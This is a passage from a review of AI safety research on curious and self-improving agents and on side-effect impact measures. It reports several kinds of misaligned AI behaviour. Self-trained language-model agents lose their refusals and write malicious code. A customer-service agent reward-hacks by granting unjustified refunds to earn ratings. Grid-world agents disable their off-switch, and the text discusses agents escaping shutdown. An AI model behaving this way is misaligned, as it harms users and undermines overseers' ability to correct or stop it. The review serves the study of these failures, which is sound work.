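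### An agent that stops exploring

The theorem does not apply to AIXI, Hutter's ideal reinforcement learner, because AIXI is not asymptotically optimal. It weighs the expected benefit of each experiment against the downsides and may eventually stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler agent that draws the best conclusions from a small set of hypotheses.

The agent has two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to the hypothesis that the second action never starts giving rewards, and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each starting step i, which is 1/4 for step 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

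If the agent never tries the second action, its value is 0.5. If it tries once at step 0 and continues only if that pays, its value is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

The first term is the chance of finding the full reward at once. The second is the chance of failure multiplied by the value that remains after one step without reward. Since 0.5875 is more than 0.5, the agent should explore.

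Now suppose it tries the second action at step 100 and receives nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100, and the probability that the action never pays rises to 102/103. A further attempt is now worth at most

(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455

even if the action would pay the full reward from that moment in every remaining case. This is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries again. By the same arithmetic, a failure at step 9 or later is already enough to end its exploration.

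If the second action starts giving reward at step 150, this agent will miss half of the available reward forever. Asymptotic optimality rules out that loss, but an agent must risk such losses to leave some dangerous things untried. Given their theorem, Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable to stop exploring.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem does not specify when the destruction occurs. An agent can explore more and more rarely without ever stopping. An agent that explored with probability 1/t at step t, for example, would explore about 14 times in its first million steps. A robot that explored this rarely might wear out long before the destruction the theorem predicts.

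In a small simulation, Cohen and colleagues tested Inq and two weakly optimal agents in a 10-by-10 maze, where each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. These agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee, an agent that leaves its exploratory moves to a mentor, avoided them. The maze was dense with traps and the agents could only plan six steps ahead, so the experiment doesn't estimate the risk in other settings.

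The theorem applies to purely curious agents only by analogy. It concerns an agent that seeks an extrinsic reward, cannot rule out any computable environment in advance, and is guaranteed to approach the best possible reward in all of them. A trained curious agent has no such guarantee. It also computes its own reward, which limits the imaginary worlds that the proof can use. In the proof, one more roll off the ramp might bring maximal reward forever. But if an agent seeks information gain and its initial beliefs have finite entropy, it has only a finite amount to learn, so no environment can keep giving it the maximum reward. Endless static could keep giving the maximum to an agent rewarded for prediction error, but the proof would still apply only if that agent approached the best possible reward in every computable world.

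The resemblance is closest for Inq and BayesExp (one of the weakly optimal agents), which explore by seeking information gain, like the knowledge-seeking agent KL-KSA. KL-KSA avoids inescapable traps that it can foresee, but Inq also plans short expeditions and counts only what it will learn before each one ends. Inq can therefore judge a short expedition into a trap worthwhile, much as the information-seeking robot with three steps left did with breaking the camera.

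The second half of the proof carries over more easily because it only requires the agent to make repeated attempts, for whatever reason. Many trained agents choose their actions partly at random. Suppose a robot always gives every action at least a 1% chance, and its lens breaks if it takes three particular actions in a row at the top of the ramp. Each visit to the top then has at least a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the lens. Over ten million visits, the lens is almost certain to break, whatever the robot's reward is.

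### Death in universal agents

Whether an ideal agent avoids death depends on the value it gives to dying. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define death as the point at which the environment returns no further observation. AIXI's beliefs have room for this because the probabilities it gives to the possible next observations can sum to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall,

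L = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a)

as the probability that the agent dies after history h and action a. The sum runs over the possible observations e, and ν is the agent's model of the environment. They prove that an agent that maximises value behaves as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0.

Whether a reward of 0 is good or bad depends on the other rewards. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if its rewards are never negative, provided it has some better option. If its rewards are always negative, it takes any action that leads to certain death. This is unusual because subtracting the same amount from every reward does not normally change which policy is best.

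*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which death is only probable. A safe action gives a reward of 1. A dangerous action gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of killing the agent before it receives the reward. With discount weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always choosing the safe action has a value of 1, and always choosing the dangerous one has a value of 2/3. If the dangerous action's reward were more than 3, it would be the better choice, so non-negative rewards don't deter every risk. Subtracting 3 from both original rewards also makes the dangerous action better, with a value of −1/3 compared with −2 for the safe one, because an early death stops the negative rewards.

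Prediction error and information gain are never negative, so by this reasoning an agent rewarded for either has an incentive to stay alive. A reward for predictability that subtracts the prediction error is never positive, so an agent with that reward would prefer a complete shutdown to any future it could not predict perfectly.

Experience can also make an agent overconfident. Martin and colleagues prove that as AIXI survives, its estimate of the chance that its next action will kill it goes to zero, even if the true chance does not. Only the agent's death would be evidence for the higher risk, and it can't learn from its own death. Suppose a robot initially thinks it equally likely that each climb has a 10% risk of destroying it or no risk. After surviving 20 climbs, it gives the risky hypothesis a probability of only about 11%, although the next climb is as dangerous as the first.

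The effect is limited to risks that the agent has taken. If it has always stayed away from a cliff, its survival is no evidence about what a jump would do, and it may go on believing that the jump is fatal. Martin and colleagues write that AIXI "learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal". Unlike an agent that dies, a robot that breaks its camera can learn from the accident, but only after it has lost the camera.

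Wyeth and Hutter question whether the shortfall in AIXI's probabilities represents death. Some of AIXI's hypotheses are programs that stop making predictions, and the shortfall can equally well represent total ignorance of what comes next. They know of no strong argument that the shortfall tends to match a real chance of dying. The results about seeking and avoiding death still hold if the designer explicitly models death as a permanent state with a reward of 0.

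## Unwanted behaviour in skill-learning robots and self-directed language-model agents

There appears to be no documented case of a trained agent breaking a sensor to gain novelty. This is weak evidence that an agent would not do so, because few researchers have created the necessary conditions. Simulated cameras usually cannot break, and a physical robot that learns skills may not learn from camera images. For example, the four-legged robot in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes its skills by joint angles and body height.

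Researchers have observed simulated robots rolling on the ground or entering hazardous areas, and physical robots wearing out or hitting objects. They have also found that language-model agents carry out harmful requests more often after training themselves. Some of these agents set their own goals during training, while others worked on tasks that people gave them.

### Rolling, tripping and entering hazards in simulation

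Skill discovery without a safety term readily produces behaviour that could harm a physical robot. DIAYN's simulated bodies learned to fall over as well as to run. In *Do's and Don'ts*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained METRA, a more recent method that rewards skills for reaching states many time steps apart. They used two simulated bodies, the Cheetah and the four-legged Quadruped, and gave METRA no task.

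On the Quadruped, METRA mainly learned to move by rolling. METRA rewards getting far from the start but not staying upright. Kim and colleagues consider rolling and flipping unsafe because they could damage a real robot, but neither has any negative consequence in the simulator. They measured how much ground the skills covered and how well they would score on a running task, but not what share of them involved rolling.

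In another test, the researchers labelled the left side of each environment hazardous and the right side safe. A method gained a point for each safe state it covered and lost a point for each hazardous one. METRA spread over both sides because it is designed to reach as many states as possible, and the hazard existed only in the scoring. Unlike the agent that "danced with skulls" in Montezuma's Revenge, it had no particular incentive to approach the danger.

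Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, measured the harm from using such skills in a later task. Their agent moves through a circular room with four fixed hazardous areas and senses only its own coordinates. It first learns skills on its own, without a task. The designers then give a second controller the goal of travelling between random points outside the hazardous areas, which it does by picking one skill per step. This controller earns a reward only for arriving and receives no information about the hazards.

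The table compares DIAYN with LSD, which rewards skills for covering distance, and with HaSD, which adds to LSD a reward learned from simulated human preferences. The figures are averages over nine training runs, with 1,000 test goals.

| Method | Safety information during skill learning | Goals reached | Hazard cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN | None | 23.9% | 23.9 |
| LSD | None | 99.5% | 12.0 |
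| HaSD | Simulated preferences | 98.5% | 6.7 |

With LSD's skills, the controller almost always reached the goal but incurred nearly twice the hazard cost it did with HaSD's. DIAYN's two figures are identical, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. If its cost is correct, the controller may have incurred it by wandering through the room without finding the goal. These costs don't measure the share of skills that are unsafe.

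A low rate of unsafe behaviour can also mean that an agent has learned very little. Hussonnois and colleagues trained LSD on five simulated robots in a square room with hazards. A simple point-shaped robot and a racing car learned to cover much of the room and often entered the hazardous areas. Another car, a dog-like robot and a four-legged "ant" failed to learn useful skills and rarely entered those areas because they hardly moved around the room. Rates of unsafe behaviour are therefore hard to compare between agents that differ in ability.

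### Wear and breakage on physical robots

*Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a physical robot, a small four-legged D'Kitty, that learned with only a skill-discovery reward. It collected around 300,000 samples over three days, in about 20 hours of training that included hardware maintenance.

Within the first hour, the robot learned to stay upright, which made its episodes last longer. Over the next several hours, it learned to move without falling and developed various gaits. Although nobody had given it a task, it had a reason to avoid falling, much like the curious game players that learned to stay alive. A harness and tether also partly restrained the robot, which may have limited the damage from falls.

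Grillotti and colleagues name falling as a skill that can damage a robot, and they discouraged it from the start by defining a set of safe postures. Their Unitree A1 robot trained on hardware for five hours. People partly set its goals, since they rewarded it for moving forward while it learned many different ways to do so. Someone had to bring it back whenever it left the training area.

*The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of breakage. The paper's robot weighs 1.2 kilograms and walks on four 3D-printed legs. People chose its goal, to move back and forth across a small circle, but the robot had to learn to walk by trial and error. In one set of five 80-minute trials, a leg broke once, and the researchers repaired it within ten minutes. One break in less than seven hours is too few to estimate a rate. The paper is inconsistent about which of two learning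 algorithms was controlling the robot at the time, and it mentions a missing screw that may have put extra load on the leg.

The researchers saw other damage while developing the robot. Repeated impacts wore down the tips of its feet, the stress of walking fractured a hip cover, and cracks appeared in the leg housings and the outer shell. One leg shell, however, failed after a person overloaded it by hand. Lupu and colleagues strengthened the weak parts and gave the robot rubbery "socks". For one algorithm, they also cut the initial period of random movement from 5,000 steps to 2,000 (about four minutes), partly because random actions could damage the robot.

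The robot sometimes got tangled in its own cables, and the experimenter had to pause the trial to free it. This happened more often with the algorithm that made the robot move more. As in the simulated rooms, the agent that learned to do more had more opportunities to run into problems.

### An arm that hit a camera

The observed event closest to the standard example is a collision between a robot arm and a camera. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let a language-model agent control robots by writing, running and revising programs. The model's weights stayed fixed, and the agent stored what it learned in its programs and notes.

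In one session the agent controlled a Franka arm with one camera on its wrist and one on each side of the table. A person typed instructions to open the drawer of an air fryer, put a banana inside and close the drawer. The agent first did this step by step, which took about 75 minutes, and then wrote a program to do it automatically. On the program's first run, the arm moved into an unusual posture and its elbow hit the left camera. A safety stop ended the run. The collision also displaced the right camera.

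The collision was an accident. The agent was pursuing a goal that a person had set, it had no reward for novelty, and the collision interrupted its task. It also meets Lindner and colleagues' test for an accident, because a better policy for the same goal would have kept the elbow away from the camera. The robot's software checked planned movements against joint limits, the workspace boundaries, the table and the robot's own body, but the paper does not list the side cameras among these checks.

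The left camera still worked after the collision, but the software kept reporting its old position, so measurements from its images would have been wrong. The agent estimated the new position by matching features in images from before and after the collision. With this correction, fixed landmarks appeared within 2 to 9 millimetres of their earlier positions. The right camera had moved too far to correct, and the agent stopped using it.

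The agent then restricted the arm to natural postures and added keep-out zones around both cameras. Later in the session, someone placed the banana in front of the left camera. The agent declined to pick it up, because the forearm would have passed within about a centimetre of the camera, and asked the operator to move the banana. Four of the program's eight remaining runs succeeded without help, including one after the operator moved the fryer and one after the operator rotated it.

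Losing the right camera had much the same effect as sensor damage for the rest of the session, though neither camera broke. The agent's task gave it a reason to recalibrate and protect the left camera, because its program needed accurate measurements of the fryer. A reward for prediction error would not have given it that reason.

Huang and colleagues report other mishaps, also during tasks that people had set. A two-armed wheeled robot swung its base into a cabinet while turning, in the first of three attempts to tidy a room. Another time, it overloaded a wrist by lifting a bucket from a squat, and the operator advised it to stand up first. The agent recorded a rule after each mishap and followed it in later programs.

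Simulation lets agents make more mistakes without damaging a robot. In one simulated task, the agent made a humanoid robot carry a hammer over a bar on the floor and recorded its falls. The robot crossed successfully in all 27 attempts when its trailing foot was less than 35.5 centimetres from the bar, but fell in 4 of 13 when the foot was farther back. The agent used these results to decide where the robot should place its feet. A physical humanoid might break before it had fallen often enough to produce such figures.

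### Language-model agents that write their own tasks

A language-model agent has no lens to crack, but training itself can weaken the safeguards its developers gave it. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe self-improvement as a repeated update of the agent's parts:

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

Here θ stands for the parts of the agent that can change: its language model's weights, its notes on earlier attempts, its tools, and its workflow (the sequence of steps it follows). The agent attempts a task, and the attempt yields a record, τ, and feedback, r. The rule f then changes one or more of the parts, and the changed agent attempts the next task. Either a person or the agent can supply the task, and the feedback can come from the environment or from the agent's own assessment. When this process leads to unintended harm, Shao and colleagues call it misevolution.

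Absolute Zero, a method for training language models to reason, is the clearest example of an agent that sets its own goals. One model both proposes coding problems, such as predicting what a short program returns for a given input, and tries to solve them. The system runs the code to check both the problem and the answer. The model receives reward as solver for correct answers and as proposer for problems it can learn from. The proposer's reward therefore favours problems much as a robot might favour goals of intermediate difficulty.

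Shao and colleagues compared four Absolute Zero models with the Qwen2.5 models they were trained from. They made harmful requests without any trick to get around the models' safeguards. The table shows percentage scores before and after self-training. The first three tests measure safe responses, and the last measures refusals to write malicious code.

| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | Refusals of malicious code |
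|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7 billion parameters | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | Not tested |
| General, 14 billion | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | Not tested |
| Coding, 7 billion | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Coding, 14 billion | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

Every score fell. The smaller coding model refused 50 of the 160 requests for malicious code before self-training and one afterwards. Shao and colleagues note that safety declined even when the self-written training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. When they repeated the training for 200 steps and tested the models every ten, safety declined gradually.

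These results do not show that the self-set goals caused the decline. The experiment had no comparison group trained for as long on human-written problems, and Shao and colleagues cite research suggesting that safety training is shallow and easily eroded.

Greater competence may also explain part of the decline. The general models were base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Such a model may respond to a harmful request with something useless, which a judge would probably count as safe. Once the model gets better at following instructions, it might give a harmful answer instead. This explanation fits the malicious code figures less well, because they count refusals, and a useless answer is not a refusal.

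Safety also declined in models that had already been through further training. AgentGen uses a language model to invent environments and planning tasks, then trains an agent on them. This training made a 70-billion-parameter Llama assistant less safe. SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer, generates new practice tasks from its recent failures. In a test of risky computer tasks, its rate of completing the unsafe action rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. The rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% for phishing websites but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% for tasks involving captchas.

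Completing an unsafe action takes skill, so better computer use may account for some of SEAgent's increase. But after self-training, the agent also carried out harmful instructions it had explicitly refused before, including a request to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to startle viewers.

The agents had set their own practice tasks, but the harmful goals in the tests came from people or websites. The results therefore show that the agents complied more readily with harmful requests, but not that they invented harmful goals.

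Shao and colleagues tried to repair one of the Absolute Zero models with a short round of safety training. The share of safe responses on HarmBench rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original 64.0%.

### Losing safeguards without retraining

An agent can also become less safe while its weights stay the same. In the experiments that show this, people set the tasks and the agent learned from its own attempts.

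A coding agent using the model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a set of software problems three times and wrote notes on useful strategies. It refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code without the notes and 54.4% with them, while the share of requests that produced the malicious code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. When Shao and colleagues told the agent to treat its notes as reference material and make its own decision, it refused 66.9% of the requests.

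Feedback from customers can have a similar effect. The researchers wrote 40 test cases for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each included a history in which a shortcut had tended to earn good feedback. Seven language models took an unsafe shortcut in 71.8% of cases on average, but never without the history. In one medical case, the agent reassured a person who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. The 71.8% shows how easily past success can mislead a model, but it doesn't measure how often this would happen in normal use, because the researchers wrote the histories themselves.

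In a longer simulation, a customer service agent developed the habit on its own. It dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds, and Shao and colleagues gave it ten test queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour remained stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to earn ratings. This is a form of reward hacking, since the ratings were supposed to reflect good service.

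An automatic search for a better coding workflow also weakened an agent's safeguards. After 20 rounds of search, the agent made three independent attempts at each task and chose among them, instead of giving a single answer. The share of requests for malicious code that it refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. In one example, the selection step chose a complete, working attack over a harmless simulation, apparently because the working attack was more detailed.

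Shao and colleagues also count insecure tools as misevolution, but this evidence is weaker. They gave agents pairs of similar tasks, so that an agent could write a tool for the first and reuse it in a riskier setting for the second. For each of the eight models, between 56% and 76% of the 25 cases were unsafe. The test had no earlier version of the agent for comparison, so it shows that the models often write or use tools insecurely but not that self-improvement made them worse.

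### Whether safety work should come first

Sheth and colleagues give one reason for putting safety first that the customer service agent supports: a check can go out of date as a system changes. A check after round 50 would have found nothing wrong, but the agent's behaviour had changed by round 60. To apply their proposed limit on expected harm, someone would have had to foresee that the agent might learn a bad habit from a generous refund.

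The experiments more clearly support repeating safety tests after every change. Shao and colleagues recommend testing each self-modified part before it goes into use, keeping a permanent log of changes and making sure the agent can be returned to an earlier version. Returning to an earlier version works better for software than for robots, because a developer can restore old notes or weights but not a cracked lens.

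Supporters of open-ended learning cite its potential, and exploration has already brought large practical gains. On five simulated benchmarks, Huang and colleagues' agent outperformed the strongest earlier robot models by an average of 37.4 percentage points. It also learned to work with physical robots without human demonstrations.

Varied skills can help a robot cope with damage. Grillotti and colleagues disabled joints or whole legs of their robot and let it search its stock of gaits for one that still worked. This method did better than the alternatives in five of nine simulated damage scenarios and three of five physical ones. In one physical test, the robot recovered within eight attempts. A robot that had learned only one way of walking tended to perform much worse when a front leg failed.

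These gains are evidence for letting agents learn from their own experience, but not for letting them choose their own goals, because people supplied a task or a reward in both studies. The agents that Cloos and colleagues left on a simulated island are more relevant because they had no task there, and they still generally did better on later tasks. However, the sample was small, with thirteen agents in one simulated world.

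## Measuring impact with baselines and deviation measures

Researchers developed impact measures for agents that have a task. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, call the unstated part of such an agent's instructions "do nothing else" and note that it is hard to formalise. An impact measure turns it into a penalty:

R = r − λ · d(s; s′)

Here r is the task reward, s is the actual state, and the baseline s′ is the state to compare s with. The deviation measure d turns the difference between s and s′ into a number, and the designer chooses the weight λ.

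Amodei and colleagues argue for penalising all change, even though some changes are improvements, because the world is already fairly good by human standards and a random change is therefore more likely to be very bad than very good.

A penalty allows changes that the task requires, whereas a ban does not. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with the vase, which an agent can walk around, and an omelette, which it can't make without breaking eggs. A ban on irreversible changes would forbid the omelette, however large its reward. With a penalty, the outcome depends on the penalty's weight. Suppose that each broken object reduces the reward by 10, the detour reduces it by 2 and the omelette adds 50. The agent then walks around the vase but breaks three eggs to make the omelette, which yields a net gain of 20.

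### Which state to compare with

The simplest baseline is the starting state, which the agent only has to remember. But the agent is then penalized for every change, including ones it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrate the problem in a grid world that represents a sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square. It can get there equally fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, nothing can restore the starting state, so the agent knocks the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty. Researchers call it interference when an agent stops a change that it did not cause.

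The inaction baseline avoids this. It is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent is not penalized for the empty dish.

However, the inaction baseline can lead an agent to undo its own good work, which is called offsetting. In another grid world, a vase moves along a belt and will break at the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking it off, and the episode lasts 20 steps. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for the rest of the episode. Suppose the penalty for this deviation is 1 point per step and the agent rescues the vase at step 3. If it then leaves the vase off the belt, it loses 17 points over the remaining steps and ends with 33. If it puts the vase back after two steps, it ends with 48 and the vase breaks.

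*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent offsetting. At each step, the baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its latest action. The agent therefore receives a penalty for rescuing the vase only once, when it earns the reward. Afterwards the rescued vase is part of the baseline, so the agent receives no penalty for leaving it alone.

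Krakovna and colleagues tested all three baselines with a simple learning agent over 10,000 episodes, repeated with 20 random seeds. The table shows what the agent did when the deviation measure was relative reachability, which counts how many states the agent can no longer reach. They discounted distant states slightly. The last column shows results for the earlier example of the box that can get stuck in a corner.

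| Baseline | Sushi | Vase on the belt | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Took the dish away | Safe | Safe |
| Inaction | Safe | Put the vase back | Safe |
| Stepwise inaction | Safe | Safe | Safe |

An agent without any penalty behaved well most of the time in the first two worlds and failed only with the box, so the penalty mostly caused the interference and the offsetting. The researchers also chose each weight by trying eight values and keeping the one with the best hidden safety score. A designer who doesn't already know the side effects could not do that.

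Comparing only the next state misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, the baseline also includes a broken vase. To catch such effects, the impact measure can simulate the agent doing nothing from then on, once from the actual state and once from the baseline, and compare the two futures. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later step, giving less weight to more distant steps.

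This remedy leaves a problem that Lindner and colleagues illustrate with an agent that goes shopping. The agent opens the front door, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The simulated future already contains the broken vase, so the agent is penalized for it when it opens the door. Closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty, so the agent has no incentive to close it. None of these baselines distinguishes changes that were only a means to the task, such as the open door, from results of the task, such as the rescued vase. Lindner and colleagues conclude that an agent should offset the first kind but not the second.

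The 2020 paper on future tasks suggests keeping the inaction baseline and preventing offsetting by continuing to reward the agent for as long as its task remains done. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh the penalty for later side effects, that many tasks have no clear end, and that an agent rewarded for every step after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off. They regard offsetting as unsolved.

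### What counts as doing nothing

Both inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is safe. It usually is for a cleaning robot, but a car whose driver does nothing will crash. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, point out that an agent with the stepwise baseline might take its hands off the wheel because that is the least disruptive option. The baseline can also leave real side effects unpenalized. On a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash at almost any moment, so Krakovna and colleagues note that the agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

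Using a safer default, such as following the road, requires someone to design that default for each kind of task. Lindner and colleagues consider this an open problem for any task that needs continuous control.

Even for a robot that can safely stand still, "doing nothing" can be defined in more than one way. An early proposal by Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein compares the world with one in which nobody ever switched the agent on. Later work mostly compares it with one in which the agent is present but idle. The two baselines differ if, for example, the idle robot is standing in a doorway.

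Recent papers use other reference points. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) defines an imaginary action that leaves the world as it is and uses it only to calculate the penalty. The agent therefore never needs a safe way to do nothing, but the penalty would count natural changes as impact, much as it does with the starting-state baseline. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks the available actions in advance, for instance by how severe an intervention is, and counts an action as harming someone if the outcome is worse than a lower-ranked action would have produced. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) discusses a proposal to compare an agent with one that always hands control to a human. This comparison judges the agent's performance rather than its side effects, and it requires a human who can take over.

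### How far the state has moved

The most direct deviation measure is a distance between states:

d = Σ wᵢ |fᵢ(s) − fᵢ(s′)|

where each fᵢ is a feature of the state, such as the position of a box, and wᵢ is its importance. The result depends on which features the designer lists. If the list omits the vase, breaking it costs nothing.

A distance of this kind is also symmetric, so it treats breaking a vase as no worse than mending one, although only breaking it is easy. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves a related result for a planner that scores imagined futures by their distance from a goal. If the distance is symmetric and the planner looks H time units ahead, an irreversible mistake adds at most 3H to a future's score, however long the episode is. The planner may therefore prefer a risky short route to a safe long one. With an accurate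 one-way distance, the mistake adds the length of the whole episode to the score.

Measures based on reachability are one-way. Let

R(x; y) = max E[γᵣᴺ]

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from state x to state y, E is the expected value, and the maximum is over all policies. The discount γᵣ is at most 1. With γᵣ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. With γᵣ = 1, reachability is simply the best achievable probability of ever getting there.

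Unreachability asks how hard it is to return to the baseline:

d = 1 − R(s; s′)

Like any plain test of reversibility, it ignores the size of an effect, because every irreversible change gets the maximum of 1. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability to correct this:

d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all states x, and |S| is the number of states. The measure is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline. States that have become easier to reach do not offset the losses.

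Attainable utility, which Turner and colleagues introduced, replaces states with goals:

d = (1/n) Σ |Vᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)|

Attainable utility preservation penalizes an agent when its ability to achieve a set of auxiliary goals changes, though the agent does not pursue those goals. The designer supplies n auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function, and Vᵢ(s) is the most reward the agent could collect for goal i from state s. Relative reachability is close to a special case of this method, with one goal for reaching each state and a penalty only when the agent's ability decreases.

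### A box in a four-by-four room

A small example shows how the measures differ. A room has 16 cells, and a box stands in the second row and second column. An agent can walk to any free cell and push the box one cell at a time, but can't pull it. A state consists of the box's position and the agent's, so there are 16 × 15 = 240 states.

While the box is in one of the four middle cells, the agent can walk around it and push it in any direction, so it can still reach all 240 states. Once the box touches a wall, the agent can't get behind it to push it away. It can only slide the box along that wall, which leaves 4 × 15 = 60 states. A box in a corner is stuck, which leaves 15 states, one for each position the agent can occupy.

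The table compares three outcomes, without discounting, with a baseline in which the box has not moved. The second column counts cells that have gained or lost the box. The last column uses three auxiliary goals: returning the box to its starting cell, moving it to the bottom wall, and moving it into the top-right corner. Each goal is worth 1 if the agent can still achieve it and 0 otherwise.

| Final position of the box | Changed cells | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
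|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cell to the right | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Against the top wall | 2 | 1 | 180/240 = 0.75 | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 |
| In the top-left corner | 2 | 1 | 225/240 ≈ 0.94 | 1 |

Counting changed cells gives all three outcomes the same score. Unreachability separates the harmless push from the other two but scores the wall and the corner the same. The remaining measures rank all three sensibly. But attainable utility would miss the loss if the only auxiliary goal were for the agent to stand in the middle of the room, because the agent can do that wherever the box is stuck.

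The baseline determines how often the agent is penalized. With stepwise inaction and relative reachability, pushing the box against the wall incurs a penalty of 0.75λ. Pushing it on into the corner adds 45/240 ≈ 0.19λ, for a total of 0.94λ. If a route that avoids the corner takes two extra moves and each move reduces reward by 1, the agent chooses that route when λ is above about 2.1. With the ordinary inaction baseline, the agent incurs the 0.94λ penalty again at every later step, so a smaller λ is enough to make it avoid the corner.

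Relative reachability takes a lot of computation in larger worlds. This room already has 240 × 240 = 57,600 pairs of states, and a second box would multiply that number. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a sample of representative states. Attainable utility needs only one value estimate per auxiliary goal.

### Worlds where every action changes everything

A deviation measure can fail because it describes the state in too much detail. In a chaotic environment, any movement eventually changes the position of every air molecule. If the measure counts those positions, every action has a large impact and the agent does best by standing still. Giving the penalty a smaller weight lets the agent move again, but the agent may also cause real damage, because the penalty for a hurricane is close to the penalty for an ordinary change in the weather. Lindner and colleagues add that the problem gets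 worse as agents get better at predicting the detailed consequences of their actions.

Armstrong and Levinstein recommend coarser features, so that two states with the same weather count as equal even if the air molecules differ. Lindner and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because small actions can also change coarse features such as the weather, and an advanced agent might improve its own description of the world in ways the designer does not control.

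Measures of reachability and attainable utility partly avoid the problem because they compare what the agent can do instead of how things look. A small, easily reversible change then costs little. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* proves a bound for auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1. If the agent can certainly get from either of two states to the other within k steps, no auxiliary value can differ between them by more than

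(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)

With a discount factor of 0.97 and k = 2, the bound is 1.97, compared with about 33 for a change that the agent can't undo. The bound is less helpful in a truly random world, where the agent may never see exactly the same state twice.

### Gains in ability and other people's options

Relative reachability penalises only losses, while attainable utility also penalises gains. Turner and colleagues defend penalising an agent for becoming more capable with the example of an agent that is about to be shut down. Once it is off, it can achieve none of its auxiliary goals, so escaping shutdown increases its abilities compared with the baseline. A penalty on losses alone would allow the escape. Consistent with this argument, Krakovna and colleagues found that, with the ordinary inaction baseline, discounted measures led the agent to disable its off-switch when they penalised only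 losses, but not when they penalised any change. They also note that penalising gains can obstruct changes people would welcome.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) instead penalizes its agent only for negative changes in value, measured against the stepwise inaction baseline, because the aim is to punish only actions that harm the environment. Given the argument about the off-switch, this is probably riskier for an agent that could interfere with its own shutdown.

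Neither choice protects other people directly. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that attainable utility preservation and the future-tasks method protect the agent's own options. For example, a robot that locks a door and keeps the key can still open it, so it has lost almost nothing by its own measure, but the people outside can no longer get in. The paper proposes limiting harm to others first and letting the agent pursue its objective only within that limit. This addresses the objection, but the designer must then define harm to each person affected.

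### Tests in small grid worlds

Before researchers tested impact measures in the box environment, *AI Safety Gridworlds* showed how ordinary agents behave in it. The agent earned 50 for reaching the goal and lost 1 per step. A hidden score subtracted another 5 if the box ended up against a wall and 10 if it ended up in a corner. The researchers trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each with 20 random seeds, and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms learned to collect nearly all the visible reward and ignored whether the box could be moved back. This was expected, because their reward included no term for the box.

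Turner and colleagues then tested attainable utility preservation in five grid worlds, with the reward

R = r − λ · Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Dividing by the second sum keeps the penalty on the same scale whatever the size of the auxiliary rewards.

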